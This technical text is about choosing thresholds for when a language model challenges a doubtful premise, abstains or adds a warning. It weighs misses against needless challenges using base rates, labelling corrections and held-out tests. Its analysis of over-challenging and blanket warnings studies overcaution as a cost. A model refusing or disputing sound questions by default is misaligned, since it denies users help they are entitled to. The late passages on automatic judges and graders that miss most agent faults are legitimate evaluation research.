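Operators can set different thresholds for different responses to the same risk. In *Deployment-Centered Evaluation*, Unell, Fuentes and colleagues (2026) studied a language model built into the patient records system of an American academic medical centre. They trained a classifier to predict, before the model replied, whether the clinician would give the reply a thumbs-down. A thumbs-down does not mean that the question had a false premise, or even that the reply was wrong, but choosing a threshold for this classifier has the same structure as choosing one for abstention.

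The classifier had an AUROC of 0.72 on 427 later queries, 39% of which had ended in a thumbs-down. The table shows what would have happened at five thresholds.

| Threshold | Queries flagged | Flags that were right | Thumbs-downs caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.833 | 6% | 88% | 13% |
| 0.565 | 32% | 59% | 48% |
| 0.365 | 62% | 52% | 82% |
| 0.206 | 81% | 46% | 94% |
| 0.102 | 97% | 40% | 99% |

Unell and colleagues suggest the highest threshold for withholding a reply, because missing a useful reply is a real loss for a clinician. That threshold would have stopped 22 unwanted replies and only three acceptable ones. They suggest low thresholds for showing a warning or running an extra check, because an unnecessary warning does little harm.

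At the lowest threshold, though, the warning would appear on 97% of queries. A reply with a warning would have a 40% chance of a thumbs-down, compared with 39% for all replies, so the clinician would learn almost nothing from the warning. An extra automatic check at this threshold could still be useful, since false alarms don't make a program less reliable, but it would have to run on almost every query.

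These thresholds rest on assumptions about how harmful each kind of error is relative to the other. Unell and colleagues chose several weightings of catching unwanted replies against avoiding false alarms, then picked the threshold that scored best under each. They did not test how clinicians reacted to withheld replies or warnings. Clinicians rated only 1.6% of the system's replies, and those who did may not be typical. In cardiology, physicians rejected 9 of the 10 replies they rated and nurse practitioners only 1 of 40, so how much harm a bad reply does may vary a good deal even within one department.

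### Which error is worse

The argument for treating misses as worse is that they are harder to notice. A fluent answer to a false-premise question looks like a fluent answer to a sound one and seems to confirm what the asker already believed, so the asker has no reason to check it and may repeat the mistake for years. After a false challenge, the asker at least knows there is a disagreement. Someone who knows the premise is true can say so or look elsewhere, and loses only a minute.

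This argument is convincing for users who know their subject but weaker for those who are unsure, since Jones and colleagues found no general advantage for the truth. For an unsure user, a false challenge is as hard to notice as a miss. The false challenge may even do more harm, because the user arrived with a true belief and leaves with a false one.

Those who worry more about false challenges point out that users stop heeding a model that keeps objecting. They also point out that the large majority of questions are sound, which is true, but the base rate already accounts for this, so it should not change the cost ratio.

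The second point does add to the harm of each false challenge. Jones and colleagues' participants became much harder to persuade once they had seen an assistant give bad advice. Suppose a miss does 4 units of harm, a false challenge does 1, and half of all challenges are right. If each false challenge leads the user to ignore the next challenge, ignoring it does 4 units of harm half the time and prevents at most 1 the other half. That adds at least 1.5 units on average, so a false challenge does at least 2.5 units of harm, and the ratio of harm from a miss to harm from a false challenge falls from 4 to at most 1.6. Nobody in these experiments saw a long run of false challenges to premises, so the size of the effect is a guess.

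Both kinds of error do less harm when users find out the truth, although the false challenges they notice also reduce their trust in the model. A programmer will soon discover a miss when the code fails, and will also notice when the model wrongly insists that a function does not exist. A person asking about history or a long-term illness may never discover either error. In that case, the persuasion figures support a cost ratio only slightly above 1, and only the particular harm that a false belief would cause can justify a higher one.

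### Replies that make both errors cheaper

A model can often answer a question and also note its doubtful premise, instead of doing only one. Kaate and colleagues' counts give some idea of how much such a note helps, because the AI character sometimes invented an answer but also mentioned that the survey had no data on the topic.

| Reply to the unanswerable question | Participants | Got it wrong |
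|---|---|---|
| Invented answer, no mention of missing data | 14 | 11 (79%) |
| Invented answer, with a mention of missing data | 14 | 5 (36%) |
| No invented answer | 26 | 1 (4%) |

The note roughly halved the errors, but far more remained than when the reply contained no invented answer. The groups are small, and the researchers did not assign the notes at random, so the difference between the first two rows could be partly chance. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) reports a similar result. When people saw arguments both for and against an AI's answer, fewer of the answers they accepted were wrong than with any other kind of explanation tested. Arguments only in favour often misled them.

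Under the earlier values, a correct answer or justified challenge scores +1, a false challenge −1 and a miss −3. Suppose adding a note to an answer removes half the harm of a miss, measured from the +1 of a correct answer, so that a miss scores −1. Suppose the note also makes a correct answer slightly worse, at 0.8. The model should then answer plainly when the probability of a false premise is below about 9%, add a note between 9% and 47%, and challenge the premise above 47%. Without the option of a note, it should switch from answering to challenging at 33%.

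On these numbers, a model with no evidence beyond a 13% base rate should add a note to every answer, which would bring back the problem of the hospital warning. If users learned to skip the notes, a note on a false-premise question would help them no more than a miss. A model should therefore add a note only when it has some evidence beyond the base rate, and should name the doubtful premise instead of giving a general caution. Kim and colleagues' preferred replies did this mildly, saying only that the system could not verify a particular claim.

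Asking a clarifying question takes the user one more message, whether or not the premise is true. It works well for slips and ambiguous wording. "Do you mean radium?" will help a user who typed the wrong element, but a user who believes that Curie discovered uranium will answer no, which still leaves open whether the model should challenge the premise.

Searching first takes time and computing but doesn't reduce the user's trust. In Wang and colleagues' tests, it reduced Gemini's misses without noticeably increasing its false challenges. It helps less with obscure subjects, where a search may find nothing to confirm or refute the premise.

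A model can also correct itself later in the conversation. *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026) compared three ways of correcting a social chatbot's false statement. All three reduced belief in the statement equally well, but the chatbot kept its credibility only when it corrected itself. A prompt correction would reduce the harm from both a miss and a false challenge, if something such as a later search or the user's objection reveals the error.

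## Working out the threshold for a given deployment

To set a threshold, an operator needs the base rate in the deployment, a cost ratio, and the likelihood ratio of the model's evidence against a premise. The operator can estimate the base rate and the likelihood ratio by labelling real questions, but the cost ratio is a matter of judgement.

### Sampling real questions

The sample should be a random draw from all the questions people ask. Rated questions are easier to collect, but the people who rate them don't represent all users. In the hospital that Unell and colleagues studied, residents used the system often but seldom rated it, while registered nurses rated it much more often than average.

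Before labelling starts, the operator should define a false-premise question, most usefully as one whose premise the model ought to challenge. On the forum where Yu and colleagues found a rate of about 25%, another team found 10% using a narrower definition. If wrongly abstaining and wrongly answering are equally bad, that difference raises the likelihood ratio needed to abstain from 3 to 9.

The number of labels depends on the base rate π and the margin of error the operator will accept. For 95% confidence, it is roughly

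n = 1.96² × π × (1 − π) / margin²

An operator needs about 480 labels to estimate a rate of 13% to within 3 percentage points, and about 570 to estimate a rate of 1.5% to within 1 point. The second estimate is much less useful for setting a threshold. If wrongly abstaining and wrongly answering are equally bad, a range of 10% to 16% puts the likelihood ratio needed to abstain between 9 and 5.3, while a range of 0.5% to 2.5% puts it between 199 and 39. Estimating the lower rate with the same relative precision as the higher one would take about 4,700 labels.

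A lookup service can avoid most of that work. If its search finds 90% of real items and no invented ones, as in the earlier library example, people need to check only the failed searches, about 530 of the 4,700 requests. This works only if the search requires an exact match, since a looser one may return something similar to the invented item.

Labellers should keep the questions they find hard to judge. Wang and colleagues discarded chatbot questions that they couldn't judge without specialist knowledge, and many operators will want to do the same. Suppose labellers can't decide on 60 questions out of 480 and find false premises in 13% of the rest. The true share in the sample could be from 11%, if all 60 are sound, to 24%, if none are. Paying a specialist to settle those 60 would improve the estimate more than labelling several hundred more easy questions.

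Several questions from one conversation tell the operator less than the same number from different people, because a user may repeat a mistaken belief. The margin of error should allow for this. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which compares reviews of 82 scientific papers, handles a similar problem by randomly resampling whole papers 10,000 times and recalculating the result each time. An operator can do the same with whole conversations.

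### Correcting for labelling errors

Many operators will use a language model to label questions, because it can label all of them cheaply. Its raw count is usually too high when false premises are rare, since even a small error rate on the many sound questions produces a lot of wrong flags. The standard correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, is

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

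Sensitivity is the share of false-premise questions that the labeller flags, and specificity is the share of sound questions that it leaves unflagged. People measure both by labelling a separate set of questions and comparing their labels with the labeller's. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the formula's margin of error on the assumption that this set is independent of the questions being counted.

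Xiong and colleagues observed a false-premise rate of 16.1% among suggested questions about medicines. If their labeller was 90% accurate on both false-premise and sound questions, the corrected rate would be (0.161 + 0.9 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.9 − 1), or about 7.6%. In 1,000 questions, the labeller would correctly flag 69 of the 76 with false premises and wrongly flag 92 of the 924 sound ones, for a total of 161. If abstaining on a sound question is as bad as answering a false-premise one, the correction raises the likelihood ratio needed to abstain from 5.2 to 12.

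The labeller's real accuracy is uncertain. If its sensitivity and specificity both matched its 75% agreement with human labels, the formula would give an impossible rate of −18%. A labeller that wrongly flags a quarter of sound questions can't produce an overall flag rate as low as 16.1%, so its specificity must have been at least 84%. Part of the explanation may be that the 75% covers several types of question, including dangerous ones, and some of the disagreements may not have involved false premises. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* sets its estimate to zero when the observed rate is too low for the formula. An operator would do better to treat an impossible result as a sign that the error rates came from the wrong kind of question.

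Even a plausible corrected rate can be very imprecise. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty in the labeller's error rates. If the two 90% figures in the example came from human labels on 100 false-premise and 100 sound questions, the interval would run from zero to about 14%. Most of the uncertainty comes from the specificity, so the paper's rule for dividing up the human labels would assign about five in six to sound questions. This would reduce the margin of error by about a fifth.

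For most of the deployments considered here, the operator could do better still by using human labels alone. If people labelled 200 random questions and found false premises in 7.6% of them, the margin of error would be less than 4 percentage points either way. Lee and colleagues work out when correcting a machine's labels beats using the same human labels directly. With a machine labeller that is 90% accurate on each kind of question, correction is better only if the true rate is between 17% and 83%. At a true rate of 13%, the labeller would have to be at least 91.5% accurate for correction to be better, and at 1.5%, at least 98.6%.

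Human and machine labels can also be combined. PPI++ starts with the rate of false premises that people find in a sample, then adjusts it using the difference between the machine's flag rates in that sample and in the full logs. Suppose people find false premises in 13% of a sample, and the machine flags 20% of that sample but only 18% of all questions. The sample probably has slightly too many false premises. If the machine's labels get a weight of one half, the estimate falls by half of the 2-point difference, to 12%. The weight is chosen to make the estimate as precise as possible, so a poor machine labeller has little influence.

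Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that PPI++ performed much better than the Rogan-Gladen correction in simulations with a weak labeller. But Lee and colleagues show that the basic method behind PPI++ is biased when the human-labelled set has a different mix of classes from the questions being counted, while Rogan-Gladen is not. PPI++ therefore suits an operator whose human labels are a random sample from the deployment, and Rogan-Gladen suits one who has measured the labeller on a test set with equal numbers of each kind of question.

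### Choosing a cost ratio

The cost ratio is the number of sound questions an operator would let the model wrongly challenge to prevent one miss. A pharmacist or a librarian can estimate this number from experience. Anyone who proposes a ratio far above 1 should be able to name the harm that justifies it.

With a medicines assistant, most misses might leave someone with a harmless mistake, about as bad as a needless challenge. Suppose that one miss in 20 leads someone to stop taking a drug they need, and that the operator considers this 180 times as bad. The average miss is then 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 180, or about 10 times as bad as a needless challenge. The 180 is a value judgement. Researchers could measure the one in 20, but nobody seems to have done so. If the true figure were one in 100, the ratio would be only 2.8.

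### Three deployments

The table gives the likelihood ratio a challenge needs in three settings, with the range implied by uncertainty about each base rate. The range for the chatbot reflects sampling error in Wang and colleagues' count. For medicines, the lower rate comes from the hypothetical correction above. The lookup service's rate comes from three forum questions about things that didn't exist.

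| Deployment | Base rate | Ratio needed, equal costs | Ratio needed, miss 10 times as costly |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chatbot | 13% (8% to 21%) | 6.7 (11.5 to 3.8) | 0.67 (1.2 to 0.38) |
| Assistant for questions about medicines | 16% (7.6% to 16%) | 5.3 (12 to 5.3) | 0.53 (1.2 to 0.53) |
| Lookup service, non-existence only | 1.5% (0.5% to 4%) | 66 (199 to 24) | 6.6 (20 to 2.4) |

If the model's probability that a premise is false is already calibrated to the deployment, the threshold is 0.5 in every row when a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, and 0.09 when a miss is 10 times as bad.

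Uncertainty about the base rate can matter about as much as uncertainty about costs. For the chatbot, going from the bottom to the top of its range of base rates changes the ratio needed by a factor of three, the same as moving the cost ratio from 1 to 3. For the lookup service, the range of base rates changes it by a factor of eight, nearly as much as the difference between the two cost columns. More labels will reduce only the uncertainty about the base rate. With 480 labels, the chatbot's operator could narrow the effect of the base rate to a factor of 1.7, after which the time would probably be better spent on estimating costs.

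Some of the ratios in the last column are below 1, which means the chatbot would dispute ordinary questions by default. Few operators would accept that. An operator who rejects that result doesn't believe that the average miss is 10 times as bad as a false challenge, or has left out the damage that constant objections do to users' trust. The result may also mean that the model needs a third option, such as searching first or answering with a note about the doubtful premise.

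For the medicines assistant, the better prompt can depend on which base rate the operator uses. On Wang and colleagues' cancer questions, without outside text, Gemini 3 Flash clearly corrected 29% of false premises when it answered directly and challenged no sound questions. With a prompt tuned on both kinds of question, it corrected 50% of false premises and challenged 3% of sound questions. The extra challenges have a likelihood ratio of 21/3, or 7. If missing a false premise and challenging a sound question are equally bad, the tuned prompt is better at a base rate of 16%, where the ratio needed is 5.3, but not at 7.6%, where it is 12. If a miss is 10 times as bad, the tuned prompt is better at either rate. The 3% is only three questions out of 100, so an operator should repeat the test on many more sound questions before relying on it.

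When the lookup service searches the catalogue that holds 90% of real items, a failed search has a likelihood ratio of 10. That is enough for the service to say that an item doesn't exist if a miss is 10 times as bad as a false alarm, but if the two errors are equally bad, it should say only that it couldn't find the item. To reach a ratio of 66, the catalogue would have to contain about 98.5% of the real items people ask for. Searching a second catalogue of the same quality would raise the ratio to 100 if the gaps in the two were unrelated, but obscure items are often missing from both.

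A language model's own uncertainty is unlikely to make up the difference, because the cautious models in Jung and Gonen's tests often abstained on real concepts too. A false-challenge rate of 2% would rule out a ratio of 66 even if the model caught every invented item. Improving the catalogue will help the operator of such a service more than adjusting the threshold.

### Testing the choice on held-out questions

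An operator can test a candidate threshold by counting its errors on labelled questions that weren't used to choose it, mixed in the proportions that people ask them. Unell and colleagues' hospital data illustrate this, although their classifier predicted a thumbs-down instead of a false premise. They chose thresholds on four weeks of ratings and tested them on the next 19 weeks. The table gives the weighted total of errors for each threshold, calculated from their counts, with a needlessly flagged reply weighted as 1.

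| Threshold | Thumbs-downs missed | Acceptable replies flagged | Total cost, equal costs | Total cost, miss 10 times as costly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag nothing | 168 | 0 | 168 | 1,680 |
| 0.833 | 146 | 3 | 149 | 1,463 |
| 0.565 | 88 | 55 | 143 | 935 |
| 0.365 | 30 | 125 | 155 | 425 |
| 0.206 | 10 | 188 | 198 | 288 |
| 0.102 | 1 | 248 | 249 | 258 |
| Flag everything | 0 | 259 | 259 | 259 |

If misses and false flags are weighted equally, the best threshold is 0.565, which produces only 15% fewer errors than flagging nothing. If a miss is weighted 10 times as heavily as a false flag, the best threshold does no better than flagging every reply, which needs no classifier. An operator couldn't work out either result from the classifier's AUROC of 0.72. Comparing the best threshold with flagging nothing and flagging everything is always worthwhile.

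The same count can be used to compare prompts. Wang and colleagues' results for Gemini 3 Flash on the forum questions in CREPE, without outside text, would give the following counts for 1,000 questions if 13% had false premises.

| Method | False premises clearly corrected | Sound questions challenged | Total cost, equal costs | Total cost, miss 10 times as costly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answering | 71% | Under 1% | About 40 | About 380 |
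| Listing and checking presuppositions | 72% | 4% | 71 | 399 |
| Prompt tuned on both kinds | 82% | 11% | 119 | 330 |
| Asking first if the premise is false | 83% | 60% | 544 | 743 |

If the two kinds of error are equally bad, direct answering is much the best method at any base rate in the chatbot's range, so the operator could stop labelling and use it. If a miss is 10 times as bad as the other error, the tuned prompt is better than direct answering at a base rate of 13% but slightly worse at 8%. A more precise base rate is worth paying for only in that second case. Wang and colleagues left out questions on which CREPE's annotators disagreed, so all four methods would probably make more mistakes on live questions.

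When the base rate is low, a test set with the natural mix of questions contains few false-premise ones. At a rate of 1.5%, a test of 1,000 questions would contain only 15, and a model that caught 14 of them could have a true catch rate anywhere from 70% to 99%. The operator can collect more false-premise questions separately and weight the two error rates by the base rate afterwards. The extra questions should come from the deployment's own logs, because invented ones may be easier to spot.

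### Varying the threshold by conversation and topic

Applying a single cut-off to a checker's score means treating every question as if it had the average chance of a false premise. In Xiong and colleagues' data, the rate of false premises rises from 14.9% to 23.5% after a question that contains one. If missing a false premise and wrongly challenging a sound question are equally bad, the likelihood ratio needed to justify a challenge then falls from about 5.7 to 3.3. A model that keeps the same cut-off will challenge too few of these follow-up questions.

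The loss from using a single cut-off is small, though. Suppose a good checker has an AUROC of 0.90 and scores that follow bell curves. On questions that follow a faulty one, a cut-off set for the overall false-premise rate of 16.1% would catch 50% of false premises and wrongly challenge 3.5% of sound questions. A cut-off set for the 23.5% rate among these questions would catch 60% and wrongly challenge 6%, reducing total errors from 144 to 139 per 1,000 such questions. Before relying on this pattern, an operator would also have to confirm that it exists in real conversations.

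Separate cut-offs are more worthwhile when topics differ more. Suppose half of a chatbot's questions are on topics with a base rate of 2% and half on topics with a base rate of 24%, for an average of 13%. With the same checker, using two cut-offs instead of one would reduce errors from 94 to 80 in 1,000. Most of the benefit goes to people asking about the first group of topics, where the share of sound questions wrongly challenged falls from 2.5% to 0.1%. The harm from a mistake often varies by topic too, and an operator may be more confident in judging a mistake about a drug to be worse than one about a film than in estimating the exact base rate for either topic.

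Each topic needs its own labels, so ten topics with 480 labels each would take 4,800. With fewer labels, the estimates will vary more by chance. A common compromise is to blend each topic's count with the overall rate. If 10 of 50 questions on a topic have false premises and the overall rate is 13%, the operator might give the overall rate the weight of another 50 labels and estimate the topic's rate at 16.5% instead of 20%.

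A model whose calibrated probability already takes the topic and the conversation into account doesn't need any of this.

### Setting thresholds by user group

Details about the user can be as informative as the question itself. Unell and colleagues found that their classifier's AUROC improved by 16% when they gave it the clinician's job, the department and the name of the language model as well as the query text. A version without the text did only slightly worse than the full one. The job and department came from the hospital's records, whereas a public chatbot would usually have to guess such details from spelling, vocabulary or earlier messages.

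The objection to setting the cut-off by guessing who a user is is that it penalises people for the mistakes of others. Suppose one group of users has a base rate of 8% and another 24%, and the checker above uses the best cut-off for each, with both kinds of error weighted equally. It would wrongly challenge 1.2% of the first group's sound questions and 6.2% of the second's. Someone in the second group who has their facts right is therefore about five times as likely to be told they are wrong.

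Separate cut-offs can be defended because the second group also gets more of the corrections it needs. The model would leave 39% of that group's false premises uncorrected, compared with 67% of the first group's. A single cut-off would give both groups the same error rates but cause more errors overall. However, this defence depends on the difference in base rates being real, and it may not be. Suppose both groups have a true rate of 8%, and a labelling model with 90% sensitivity wrongly flags 5% of the first group's sound questions and 10% of the second's, perhaps because the second group writes in a less familiar style. The observed rates would be about 12% and 16%. Applying the same correction for labelling errors to both groups would leave the false difference in place, and the model would challenge the second group more often because of those errors.

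An operator should generally set thresholds by the subject of the question and by what users choose to say about themselves. A pharmacist who selects a professional mode has agreed to different treatment, while someone whose grammar suggests they are writing in a second language has not.

### Keeping the threshold up to date

A threshold goes out of date when the users, the product or the model changes. New users may ask false-premise questions at a different base rate. A new feature, such as a list of suggested questions, can change both that rate and the kind of false premise people ask about. A new model doesn't change the questions at first, but its challenges will have a different likelihood ratio.

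Unell and colleagues handled gradual change by retraining their classifier weekly on all the ratings collected so far, and its performance stayed fairly steady over the 19 weeks. They had only about 22 new rated queries a week, far too few to detect a change in a base rate. Even an operator who labels 480 random questions a month can't rule out chance as the cause of a rise from 13% to 17% between one month and the next. Smaller changes will show up only over several months.

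Automatic flags respond faster because a program can check every question. If the flag rate suddenly jumps, people should label a fresh sample, because the jump alone doesn't show that false premises have become more common. After an unexpected news event, for example, a checker with older information may flag many true premises, and lowering the threshold in response would make matters worse.

A low flag rate is even less informative. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines an automatic judge that monitored agents carrying out transactions for users. The judge caught only about a fifth of the kinds of fault that people found. In one case it reported no faults, and the paper notes that, without independent human labels, such a result puts no limit on the true rate. If a judge with a sensitivity of 20% never raised a false alarm, a reported rate of 10% would mean a true rate of 50%.

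An operator who uses a grader to detect misses and false challenges also needs to measure the grader's error rates again after replacing the model. Fiedler tested how well one grader, Mistral Large, could tell right answers from wrong ones in biology. On a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3 12B. In one of the subjects tested, using the same error rates for both models led to a confident conclusion that the better model was worse. An operator who reuses the grader's old error rates could likewise replace a good model with one that misses more false premises, while the measured results appear to improve.
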